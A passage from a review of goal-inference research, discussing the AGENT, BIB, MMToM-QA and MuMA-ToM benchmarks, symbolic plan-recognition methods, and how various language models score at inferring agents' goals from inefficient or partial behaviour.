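On familiar trials, the network looks about as good as a person. But it scored 1.0 on preference trials where the less preferred object was behind the harder obstacle, and only 0.57 and 0.67 where the obstacles were equal. It had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles and made little use of each agent's earlier choices.

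The network did worst on trials in which the surprising agent passes through a wall. Without training on trials of that type, it scored 0.05, so it nearly always rated the impossible path as less surprising than the efficient one.

BIPaCK generalised much better, but it had built-in knowledge of planning and physics. Both models received the true positions and sizes of all the objects, so these results do not depend on their ability to interpret video. In the trials with a screen, the researchers removed the screen and filled in the hidden part of the path before running either model. The models therefore seem to have judged whether the path suited the obstacle, without having to infer that a hidden obstacle existed.

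Models score well on AGENT by assuming that agents are efficient. That assumption is often sensible, because someone who walks around an empty-looking spot may well know about an obstacle that the observer can't see. But they may also have made a mistake, and AGENT's scoring doesn't account for that. A model could get full marks and still misread the agent with the wasted key.

### Inefficient agents in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

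*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) includes agents that are inefficient from the start. The agents are simple shapes that move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and a test trial, and the researchers generated 1,000 episodes for each of five tasks. They measured a model's surprise as its prediction error at the worst-predicted step, and scored pairs of videos as in AGENT.

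In the subtest on irrational agents, an efficient agent curves around a barrier eight times. Another agent follows the same curved paths with no barrier. Both then take an inefficient path in the test trial. This path should be surprising only when the previously efficient agent takes it. Earlier studies found that infants form no expectation about an agent that has been inefficient all along.

In the task on inaccessible goals, an agent first chooses the same object in every trial. In the test trial, it goes to the other object, either because barriers surround the one it prefers or for no visible reason. Only the unexplained switch should be surprising. The remaining tasks cover preferences for objects, the different preferences of different agents, and using a key to remove a barrier.

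The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on up to 28,000 simpler episodes. Two predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next video frame. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, later tested a Bayesian model called HBToM. These are the percentages of correctly ordered pairs on selected tests:

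| Test | Action network (MLP) | Action network (RNN) | Video network | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient path after the barrier changes | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Rational or irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Key needed to remove a barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks were good at predicting short paths, but the video network predicted them just as strongly for agents that had taken eight pointless detours. On the preference test, the two recurrent networks usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The MLP scored well below chance because it learned the preferred object's old location and predicted that the agent would return there. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants* (2025) notes that AI models more generally often treat locations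 as goals, and mentions later attempts at the benchmark with transformers.

HBToM did better mainly because it learns both the preferences and the efficiency of each agent. It uses the Boltzmann rule, with β in place of α as the measure of the agent's efficiency. Earlier models usually fixed this number in advance, but HBToM starts with a range of possible values and updates them after every trial.

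Suppose an efficient agent would take a pointless detour in one trial out of ten, and an inefficient agent in five. Even if the observer begins with odds of 99 to 1 that the agent is efficient, eight detours in a row make it about 4,000 to 1 that the agent is inefficient, so a ninth detour would not surprise the observer.

The model computes surprise from three quantities: the largest change in its beliefs about the goal, the largest change in its beliefs about the agent's efficiency, and the improbability of the least expected observation. It converts each to a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so one very surprising quantity makes the whole trial implausible. The researchers tuned this last stage on a synthetic validation set.

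The comparison with the networks isn't equal because HBToM received exact positions and the grid's rules, while the networks had to learn from images. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues report similar performance from a version that converted 3D observations into symbols, which suggests vision was not the main obstacle.

Learning an agent's efficiency would not be enough to solve the gem maze. In the earlier invented example, unlocking the door set back an agent that wanted the red gem by the equivalent of 11 steps, because it made the gem unreachable, and set back an agent that wanted yellow by only one. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the posterior for red from almost zero to 0.34, because the observer expects more mistakes. But at every value of β above zero, an agent that wants red is still less likely to unlock the door than one that wants yellow. The observer has to represent what the agent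 failed to foresee, and neither infant-inspired benchmark tests that.

HBToM removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals, on the assumption that the agent knows it can't get them. This assumption helps in the inaccessible-goal task, where the barriers are visible from the start, but it is wrong in the maze. There, an agent may still head for a gem it can't reach because it hasn't noticed that it will need another key.

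The agents in BIB's familiarisation trials also reach their objects, so an observer can learn their preferences from where they end up. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can carry a goal over to a new situation more than whether it can infer a goal the agent never achieved.

### Language models

A search in December 2026 found no study that measured how well language models or vision-language models infer the goals in these failed or backtracking recordings. Such a study would be easy to run. A tester could describe or show each maze, stop at the points where the volunteers answered, and compare the model's probabilities with the volunteers' probabilities and the true goal.

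The tester would have to rule out some shortcuts. "Cwoer" has the same letters as "cower", so a language model could solve that trial by spotting the anagram and ignoring the order of the agent's moves. In the maze, the agent gets stuck at a door on the way to the red gem, so naming the gem closest to the agent might work. The tester could check this by adding recordings in which the closest gem is not the goal.

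### Exact labels but few cases

These puzzles give researchers control that household videos seldom allow. The researcher knows the goal, can identify the mistaken step, and can change one key or one letter while leaving everything else the same. The rules are also short enough to give to every system, which makes it easier to distinguish poor goal inference from missing knowledge.

The main weakness is the small number of recordings. If the four types are equally represented, each domain has only four recordings of each type. Someone guessing at random among three gems would get at least two of four failures right 41% of the time. Even over all 16 mazes, a system that scores 75% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. More volunteers would make the human averages more precise but would not fix this, because the mazes would be the same.

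AGENT and BIB have many more trials, but these are variations on a small number of templates. AGENT's test set contains 480 pairs of videos but only 13 types of trial. ToMnet-G's fall from 0.90 to 0.65 shows how much a score can depend on having seen the template before.

The lists of possible goals are also short, and they exclude most of what a real observer would consider. In the maze, for example, they leave out exploring, collecting keys and blocking someone else. With only three gems, a system can identify the goal by eliminating two, even if it has no good explanation of the mistake.

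A program could generate thousands of new mazes, but its planner would determine which mistakes appear in the demonstrations. Researchers could easily add human failures with known goals by saving the attempts that volunteers abandon when a gem is out of reach.

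## Classical planning problems given to language models

Each of the two puzzle tests has only 16 main recordings, whereas planning researchers have thousands of goal inference problems. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues gave 1,879 of these problems to four language models. Some records omit some of the agent's actions, but the recorded actions are accurate and the agent always reaches its goal. The results therefore show how language models handle missing observations, but not how they interpret failed plans.

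### How the problems are made

The problems come from the *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset*, which Pereira and Meneguzzi released in 2017. It covers 15 domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery, satellites and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each problem contains the domain's rules in PDDL, an initial state, a list of candidate goals and a list of observed actions. The true goal is in a separate file.

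A planning program produces a complete plan for the true goal. The researchers then keep each action in the record with a fixed probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. They repeat the sampling up to three times for each plan and discard duplicates.

The records do not mark where actions are missing. For example, a record might show a robot hand lifting block A off block C and then picking up block P. The hand can hold only one block, so an observer has to infer that it put A down in between.

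### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner infer the goal by running an ordinary planning program twice for each candidate. The first run finds the cheapest plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O in the right order, with cost c(G, O). The second finds the cheapest plan that doesn't include them, with cost c(G, not O). The probability of the observations is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

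The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. If the observed actions take an inefficient route to G, the difference is large and the probability is low. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a posterior over goals.

In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent starts at the bottom of a grid and takes an indirect route to one of six possible goals, A to F. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves √2. After six steps, the full trip to A costs 11.2 if it includes those steps and 8.1 if it doesn't, a difference of about 3.2. For C, the difference is only 0.8. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is about 7.5 times as probable. By step 11, the method correctly favours E. Their earlier method, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it, so it would have rejected all six.

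The newer method can handle wasted steps, but it fails when the agent makes its goal unreachable. It also approximates the likelihoods using only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't, which can distort them. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half instead of one quarter.

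The costs have to be accurate too. Ramírez and Geffner tried the method on block-stacking problems with 20 candidate words and 10% of the actions observed. The true word was always among the most likely goals (six on average) when they used an optimal planner, but never when they used a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found.

### Counting landmarks

In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi score each candidate goal by how many of its landmarks, the facts that every plan for it must make true, the agent has already achieved. A goal usually consists of several facts, so they calculate the share for each fact and take the average:

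score(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ (landmarks achieved for fact g / all landmarks for fact g)

The sum covers every fact g in the goal, and |G| is the number of facts. For example, suppose block D starts on top of B, E starts on top of A, and R lies uncovered on the table. The candidate words are RED, BED and SAD, spelled from top to bottom. The observer sees the hand lift E off A and put it on D.

| Fact that RED requires | Landmarks achieved |
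|---|---|
| Nothing is on R | 1 of 1 |
| E is on D | 3 of 3 |
| R is on E | 1 of 3 |
| D is on the table | 1 of 3 |

The average is 0.67 for RED, 0.58 for SAD and 0.54 for BED, so the method chooses RED. The method never has to search for a plan, so it took less than a second per problem in Pereira and colleagues' tests, while the cost comparison could take 20 minutes.

The example also shows a weakness of the score, which measures how close a goal is to completion, not how well it explains the agent's behaviour. RED and BED both need E on D, so the two observed actions fit them equally well. RED scores higher only because R was uncovered from the start, whereas B was under D.

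This could be an advantage when a plan fails. A landmark still counts once the agent has achieved it, so if every route to the red gem goes through the first door, unlocking that door raises the score for red even if doing so wastes the key. However, Pereira and colleagues describe an optional filter that discards any goal requiring a fact that the agent has permanently made false. The filter is safe only if the agent succeeds, because after an irreversible mistake it could discard the true goal.

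### Wasteful plans and false observations

The collection includes both optimal and suboptimal plans. Pereira and colleagues group their results by domain and observability, so the scores don't show how much harder the suboptimal plans were. Ramírez and Geffner used suboptimal plans throughout two domains, Campus and Kitchen. With an optimal planner and 10% of the actions, their method included the true goal among the most likely ones in 93% of Campus problems and 88% of Kitchen problems. With at least half of the actions, it did so in every problem. These domains aren't demanding tests, though, because they have only two and three candidate goals.

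The wasted steps also come from planning software, which may not waste steps the way people do. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building datasets from multiple plans to reduce the planner's influence.

Four domains also have versions with "noisy" observations, in which every record includes at least two actions the agent didn't take, as if a faulty sensor had reported them. An agent's real mistakes differ from this noise because they change the state. If an agent drops a block in the wrong place, an observer that ignores the report will have the wrong state.

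Pereira and colleagues report that counting landmarks is robust to this kind of noise. Other methods use linear programming to estimate which actions a plan for each goal would contain, and how often. *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) reports higher accuracy and fewer wrong goals than earlier methods across noisy, partial and complete records. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* adds constraints that further improve recognition when observations are missing or noisy. Symbolic methods can therefore handle some false reports, but these results don't show that they can interpret an agent's real mistakes.

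### Four language models on the same problems

Gusmão and colleagues chose four of the 15 domains:

- **Blocks World:** a robot hand stacks lettered blocks.
- **Campus:** an observer infers a student's activity from the places the student visits.
- **Driverlog:** drivers and trucks deliver packages.
- **Dock-Worker Robots (DWR):** cranes and robots move containers.

The prompt described the model as an expert in goal recognition and explained the PDDL format. It then gave the model the rules, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, without any solved examples. The model had to score every candidate between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. It then had to list the goal or goals with the highest score before explaining its reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the true goal was on that list.

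Two of the models were OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the latter its strongest available model at the time. The others were smaller models that anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. The baseline was a simplified landmark method that divides the number of achieved landmarks by the total for the whole goal. Each system attempted each problem once. This was their accuracy over all four domains:

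| Share of actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS did best of the language models at every level. With complete plans, it solved 158 of 163 problems and the landmark method solved 161, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's accuracy dipped at 30% but improved a lot overall. GPT-4o's accuracy ended almost where it started but fell by 12 percentage points in between, though Gusmão and colleagues describe it as flat.

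The averages depend heavily on Blocks World, which supplies more than half of the problems. With complete plans, the domains look quite different:

| Domain | Average number of candidates | Average plan length | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 14.5 | 100% | 98.9% | 77.2% | 41.3% | 22.8% |
| Campus | 2.0 | 5.4 | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
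| Driverlog | 7.1 | 21.7 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 46.4% | 0% |
| DWR | 7.3 | 51.9 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 67.9% |

A complete plan ends with the true goal achieved, so the errors here mostly come from failing to track the state or misreading the final state. They are weak evidence of how well a model infers goals from ambiguous behaviour.

Qwen's scores mainly reflect missing answers. It often gave no answer, even after writing thousands of words. In Driverlog, it was right 81% of the time when given 70% of the actions, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 74%, but scored zero when given complete plans. A model that didn't understand the domain would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

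### Why the ranking changes at 10%

The ranking changes if the measure is precision, which penalises long lists of goals, instead of accuracy. These are the results with 10% of the actions:

| System | Goals returned on average | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 44.8% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67.3% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47.3% | 15% |
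| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.1 | 3.0% | 3% |

GPT-OSS falls behind the landmark method, and GPT-5.4 falls from second place to fourth. Picking one candidate at random would give a precision of roughly 10%, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are not far above chance. With complete plans, GPT-OSS leads on precision too, at 94% compared with 89% for the landmark method.

GPT-OSS's higher accuracy at 10% may come entirely from its longer answers. Pereira and colleagues had already tested what happens when the landmark method returns every goal within 10 or 20 percentage points of the best score. Their problem counts match those of Gusmão and colleagues exactly, so the two teams probably used the same problems. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of goals returned:

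| Domain, 10% of actions | GPT-OSS-20B | Landmarks within 10 points | Landmarks within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 63.1%, 6.6 goals | 59.2%, 4.6 goals | 86.4%, 8.9 goals |
| Driverlog | 65.5%, 2.8 goals | 52.3%, 1.9 goals | 76.1%, 2.6 goals |
| DWR | 73.8%, 4.0 goals | 85.7%, 4.3 goals | 94.1%, 5.8 goals |

In Driverlog, the looser landmark method was more accurate than GPT-OSS while returning fewer goals. In DWR, it was 12 points more accurate and returned only slightly more goals. The Blocks World results are harder to compare, but they don't suggest an advantage for GPT-OSS either.

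Precision also explains the dip in accuracy at 30%. GPT-5.4 returned an average of 4.6 goals when given 10% of the actions, but only 2.0 when given 30%. The shorter lists contained the true goal less often, yet precision rose from 15% to 22%. The extra evidence helped the model, though it looks harmful if accuracy is the only measure.

### Errors in the explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also examined the models' explanations and published examples from Blocks World. They didn't count how often each error occurred.

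A common error was to treat a temporary arrangement of blocks as the finished tower. GPT-OSS often applied the observed actions, counted how many facts of each candidate goal were now true, and chose the goal with the highest count. In one problem, ASH matched perfectly but was the wrong answer. An agent building a longer word ending in "ash" passes through the same arrangement, so a perfect match partway through a plan isn't conclusive.

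GPT-OSS also turned these counts directly into scores by dividing each candidate's share of matching facts by the total over all the candidates, so the perfect match received only 0.109. The scores add up to one but aren't a posterior, because they don't account for how likely the agent would be to take the observed actions if it wanted each goal.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. It was given a complete plan in which the hand put U on T and then C on U, spelling CUT. It identified this goal as already achieved but chose CURT, reasoning that the agent might be partway through a larger tower. To build CURT, the agent would need R between U and T, so it would have to undo all four actions. Choosing the goal that best explained those actions would have given CUT.

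Given another complete plan, GPT-5.4 identified that the agent had stacked and unstacked several blocks unnecessarily. It correctly disregarded these steps, but made a state-tracking error that put one block out of place in the ten-block tower, and chose the wrong goal. This is one of the few examples that show how a model handled wasteful behaviour.

GPT-4o often gave reasons that contradicted its scores. After seeing the hand put down block D, it wrote that D had no specific role in any candidate, although it had one in several, and gave every candidate the same score. In another problem, it correctly described what had happened to blocks T, A and R. It then gave MOW a score of 1.0, although none of the actions it described had moved M or O.

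These contradictions are limited evidence about the models' reasoning. The models had to write the explanation after the scores, so it may not accurately describe how they chose them. The wrong scores are still errors, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

Gusmão and colleagues also report that all four models attended less to the middle of the candidate list and that GPT-4o tended to choose the first candidate. They give no figures for the size of these effects and recommend varying the order in future tests. A tester could run each problem several times with the candidates shuffled and check whether the model still chooses the same goal.

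### Did the models fail to use the evidence?

Gusmão and colleagues argue that language models should be better suited to goal inference than to planning, because they only have to judge candidate goals, not invent a plan. They predicted that general knowledge would be enough for a competitive score when few actions were visible, and that only models able to combine evidence would improve as they saw more. They interpret GPT-4o's nearly equal scores with 10% and 100% of the actions visible as a failure to combine evidence.

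However, GPT-4o's precision roughly doubled, from 16% to 32%. In Blocks World, it returned 5.3 goals on average with 10% of the actions and 2.0 with complete plans, while its accuracy barely changed, from 43.5% to 41.3%. Random lists of the same lengths would have contained the true goal about 26% and 10% of the time. If GPT-4o had ignored the additional actions, its accuracy should have fallen much more as its lists got shorter, so it did use the evidence, though not very well.

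The interpretation fits DWR better, where GPT-4o's precision was 13% even with the complete plan, about the same as random guessing. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge instead. Asking for the goal without showing any actions would test this directly. Renaming the objects and actions, which Gusmão and colleagues leave for future work, would also help.

The models also seem to have done very different amounts of reasoning before they answered. GPT-4o produced about 900 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem and GPT-5.4 about 1,200. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 on average, depending on how many actions it saw. A list of scores with a short explanation doesn't need that much text, so most of GPT-OSS's output was presumably reasoning.

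Gusmão and colleagues asked for the scores first so that the written explanation couldn't influence them. This probably worked for GPT-4o, which had to judge the effects of up to about 50 actions without writing down any intermediate steps. GPT-OSS seems to have been able to work through the actions before scoring, and its lead over GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 may come largely from that. Writing more isn't enough to improve the scores, though, since Qwen wrote even more and did worst. A fairer comparison would let every model reason before scoring, with similar length limits. The researchers list reasoning before scoring as a next step.

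The prompt also described the list as actions the agent had performed, without saying that some might be missing, so the gaps looked like contradictions. In the example with blocks A, C and P, the record continued with the hand putting P on A. GPT-5.4 noted that the hand should still have been full when it picked up P, but correctly chose PAW anyway. Qwen met a similar gap in another problem, called the sequence impossible and refused to choose.

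GPT-OSS responded to one such gap by giving all 21 candidates the same score. The accuracy rule counts that as a correct answer, so confusion about the prompt can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its precision. Adding one sentence to the prompt about possible gaps in the record would remove this problem. It would also make the comparison with the landmark method fairer, because that method was designed for incomplete records.

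Even a symbolic method can become less accurate with more evidence. When Pereira and colleagues ran Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison on a ferry domain, accuracy fell from 89% when it observed 10% of the actions to 50% when it observed all of them. The average time rose from about 4 minutes to 17, close to the 20-minute limit, so the method was probably running out of time. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system relies on prior beliefs.

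The language model scores also date from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since. A brief search of research preprints in December 2026 found no later run of this test, though one may exist.

Rerunning the test with newer models would still leave out failed plans. Gusmão and colleagues excluded noisy observations, and even the collection's noisy records come from plans that succeed. Sokoban would be a good domain for adding failures, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. A researcher could give a short-sighted planner a known goal, record the push that makes the goal unreachable, and ask each system what the planner's goal was.

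## Household searches and other everyday tasks

Many recent tests of goal inference use computer characters that search for objects in simulated homes. Unlike the agent in the classical planning problems, these characters don't know where everything is. Someone looking for a cupcake in an unfamiliar kitchen may open five cabinets before finding the cupcake. The characters waste many steps in the same way, mostly because they lack information rather than because they plan badly.

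### Simulated homes

Puig and colleagues released VirtualHome, a 3D household simulator, in 2018. A researcher picks an apartment, places objects in its rooms and containers, gives a character a goal and lets a planning program choose the actions. The simulator can produce a video along with a record of every action, every object's location and the true goal. This gives researchers labels as exact as those in the gem maze, in scenes that look more like everyday life.

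In 2020, Puig and colleagues used an extended version of the simulator for Watch-And-Help. In this challenge, an AI agent watches a character complete a household task, such as setting a table, and then helps the character do the same task in a different apartment. Copying the character's movements won't work in the new apartment, so the agent has to infer the goal behind them. A poor result is hard to interpret because the agent may have understood the goal but helped badly. The demonstration also shows the finished task, which reveals much of the goal.

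### Imperfect knowledge and imperfect planning

Someone who opens the wrong cabinet may be planning well from a false belief, like the person who sets off for a noodle shop that has closed. The agent in the gem maze, however, could see both doors and all the keys, so its problem was imperfect planning.

To make sense of a search, an observer has to consider combinations of a goal g and an initial belief b:

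P(g, b | a₁…aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(b) × Π P(aᵢ | g, bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the person's belief, updated on everything they saw before action aᵢ. An inverse planner that assumes agents are competent can handle wrong cabinets if it tracks these beliefs, but it can't handle wasted keys.

What the person does next can help separate the two explanations. Someone who closes an empty cabinet and tries the next one is searching sensibly, but someone who keeps reopening the same cabinet has probably forgotten that it was empty or is planning badly.

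*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) makes this distinction explicit in a set of household stories about Alice and Bob. A plan for fetching an object fits a person's beliefs only if it starts where that person thinks the object is. The instructions to the model state that such a plan may be inefficient or fail.

### How MMToM-QA works

The best-known test built on these searches is *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It has 134 videos of a character looking for an object in a VirtualHome apartment, averaging 36 actions each. The 600 questions are about the character's goals and beliefs, and each has two options. A model can receive the video, a text listing the apartment's contents and the character's actions, or both. Another 1,000 videos are available for training, without example questions.

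| Type | Number of questions | What the character does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 100 | Is about to open a container that holds a certain object | Thinks the object is inside |
| 1.2 False belief | 100 | Is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object | Thinks the object is inside |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 100 | Passes a container, searches elsewhere without success and doesn't go back | Thinks the object isn't in that container |
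| 2.1 Goal with a true belief | 75 | Leaves one object behind and walks towards a container with another | Wants the object not yet seen |
| 2.2 Goal with a false belief | 75 | Walks towards a container, wrongly thinking that a certain object isn't in it | Wants a different object |
| 2.3 Goal with an updated belief | 75 | Opens a container, takes nothing and closes it | Wants an object not yet seen |
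| 2.4 Goal with future actions | 75 | Walks to a nearby container, in the direction of one further away | Wants the object further away |

The belief questions include an assumption about the character's goal, for example that Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine. In the goal questions, the model must choose which of two objects the character has been trying to get.

Jin and colleagues produced the searches with the planner from Watch-And-Help, which they say has been verified to produce human-like plans. They created the answer key using a program with access to this planner and to everything the character has seen. The program rules out combinations of goal and belief that don't fit the character's actions. Each question then pairs a remaining combination with one it has ruled out. The key therefore records what a well-informed observer could reasonably believe, which may not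 be the character's actual goal.

### A cabinet opened and closed

In one Type 2.3 question, a character named Mary walks into a kitchen. She opens and closes the second and fourth cabinets, the dishwasher, and the sixth and seventh cabinets. Finally, she opens the first cabinet, which contains a bag of chips, and closes it. The task is to infer whether she has been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle.

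The earlier containers held neither object, so those steps fit both goals equally well. Opening the first cabinet also fits both, because she didn't know what was inside. But she closed it without taking the chips, which she would have taken if she wanted them, so the answer is the condiment bottle. There is one in the microwave, which she hasn't opened yet.

The answer depends on whether Mary noticed the chips. Suppose a person who wants chips overlooks them one time in ten and closes the cabinet, while a person who wants a condiment bottle always closes it. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she wants the condiment bottle after she closes the cabinet is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The condiment bottle, which is the key's answer, is still more likely, but less certain than it would be if she never overlooked anything.

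In 2024, Jin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the text and GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, on the text and eight frames from each video. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

| Type | People, video and text | People, text only | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4V, video and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.2 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
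| 1.3 | 100 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| 2.1 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| 2.2 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| 2.3 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 2.4 | 88.9 | 68.3 | 42.7 | 52.0 |

On Type 2.3, GPT-4 answered two of 75 questions correctly and GPT-4V answered three. Guessing at random would get about 37 right and almost never fewer than 20. Reversing GPT-4's answers would have scored 97.3%. A model that scores this far below chance is responding to the detail that identifies the answer but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

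Jin and colleagues suspect that the models limited the goal to items inside the container the character opened. For Mary, that would be the chips. GPT-4V's score on Type 2.3 rose to 48.0% when it was given only the video, which supports this explanation. Without the text, it had no list of what was in each container, so the rule would have been hard to apply.

The low scores on Type 1.2 suggest a related mistake. In these questions, a character is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain the object, and the models usually answered that the character knew the object wasn't there. They seem to have treated the text's list of contents as the character's own knowledge.

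Showing GPT-4 two solved examples raised its score on Type 2.2 from 42.7% to 100%, but its score on Type 2.3 fell to zero. When asked to reason step by step, it still scored only 2.7% on Type 2.3. The error also doesn't seem to depend on how the planner searches. Jin and colleagues had three people control the character and search for assigned objects, and both models answered only two of the 15 Type 2.3 questions about these searches correctly.

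### Is the answer key secure for text alone?

Jin and colleagues checked their answer key with 180 people, who answered a sample of 120 questions. Five people answered each question in each format. For every question shown with video and text, most of the five chose the key's answer. With text alone, only 65.0% of the answers to Type 2.3 questions matched the key, which means many readers either missed something or disagreed with the key.

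In Mary's case, the text gives all the information needed: the first cabinet holds the chips, and she opened and closed it. But the reader has to find these facts in a long inventory, and the texts average about 1,600 tokens. If 30% of people found them and the rest guessed, the score would be 65%. People did better on Type 2.3 with only the video (76.7%), perhaps because watching someone look into a cabinet and close it is clearer than reading about it.

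The wording of the descriptions can also make goals harder to infer. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the descriptions sound natural, and one of their published examples lists an oven in the kitchen but then has the character open a stove. For Type 2.4, the answer can depend on the direction the character is heading, which a description may not make clear.

For text-only Type 2.3 questions, the answer key is therefore a fairly reliable guide to the simulated character, who doesn't overlook things, but a less reliable guide to what people would conclude from the text. A score of 2.7% is still poor, since it is far below the human result in any format. But a model that reads only the text and gets 70% on Type 2.3 has done slightly better than people with the same information, and shouldn't be marked down for falling short of the 83.3% that people achieved with video.

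### Newer models, prompted directly

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, tested newer models by simply asking them the questions:

| Model | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.00% | 49.67% |
| GPT-4o | 55.67% | 32.33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.67% | 44.67% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.67% | 27.33% |
| People, video and text | 97.50% | 88.50% |

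GPT-5.4 matches people on belief questions, but its score on goal questions is no better than the 50% expected from guessing. It was not necessarily guessing, since it could also get this average by still answering every Type 2.3 question wrong and about 66% of the other goal questions right. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5-8B score below chance on goals, so they probably still follow a misleading rule on some types. Separate scores for the four goal types would be much more informative than the average.

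The result also depends heavily on the test conditions. Liao and colleagues report an overall score of 73.84% for GPT-5.4, while Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) report 48.67% in *UserHarness*. Qian and colleagues used only the text, for which the human score is 82.5%, and counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. When they told GPT-5.4 to assume that each option was true and look for contradictions, its score rose to 63.33%. An openly available model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 64.17% without that instruction.

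These results show that a model can be almost perfect at working out what a character believes and still be poor at working out what the character wants. Several of today's strongest models have come out since GPT-5.4, so the results don't show how the best current models would do.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Liao and colleagues' own system, PIP-ToM, greatly improves the goal scores. It starts with a record of events from the video and the text, and builds a separate store for each character containing only what that character saw, heard, said or did. It then turns each answer option into a structured claim and searches the store for relevant evidence.

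The underlying solver is an inverse planner that uses a language model to estimate how well each option explains the behaviour. It gives each part of the explanation a score L between 0 and 1, and PIP-ToM adjusts the score with a factor Φ:

adjusted L = min(1, L × Φ)

A factor below 1 counts against the option, and a factor above 1 counts in its favour. Mary's store would show that she saw the chips and left them there, which should lower the score for chips.

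PIP-ToM raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on goal questions from 49.67% to 91.33%, and GPT-4o's from 32.33% to 90.33%. AutoToM, an earlier system that also combines a language model with inverse planning, scored 69.33% with GPT-4o. PIP-ToM's accuracy with GPT-4o fell to 76.00% when Liao and colleagues let it use the full record of events instead of the character's own store, and to 70.50% when they removed the structured claims and the adjustment factors.

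The gains are large, but they may be partly due to the regular format of the questions. Qian and colleagues wrote a program with fixed rules and no language model that scored 91.33% on the whole of MMToM-QA. They had refined the rules using the test questions, but not the answers. A high score from a system with rules for each kind of question is therefore weaker evidence of general goal inference than the same score from a model that is only asked the question.

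### Two people with different aims

A search can also fail because someone else gave bad directions. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has 225 VirtualHome scenes in which two characters help each other, hinder each other or act independently. Its 900 three-option questions ask about a character's beliefs, its social goal or its beliefs about the other character's goal.

In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine. Jessica tells him it is in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. She may have lied, or tried to help and been mistaken. The question includes the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so she must be hindering him. Shi and colleagues always supply such assumptions, because otherwise several combinations of goals and beliefs would fit the same events.

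The table gives the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 33%. The first three rows come from Shi and colleagues and the rest from Liao and colleagues:

| System | Beliefs | Social goals | Beliefs about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
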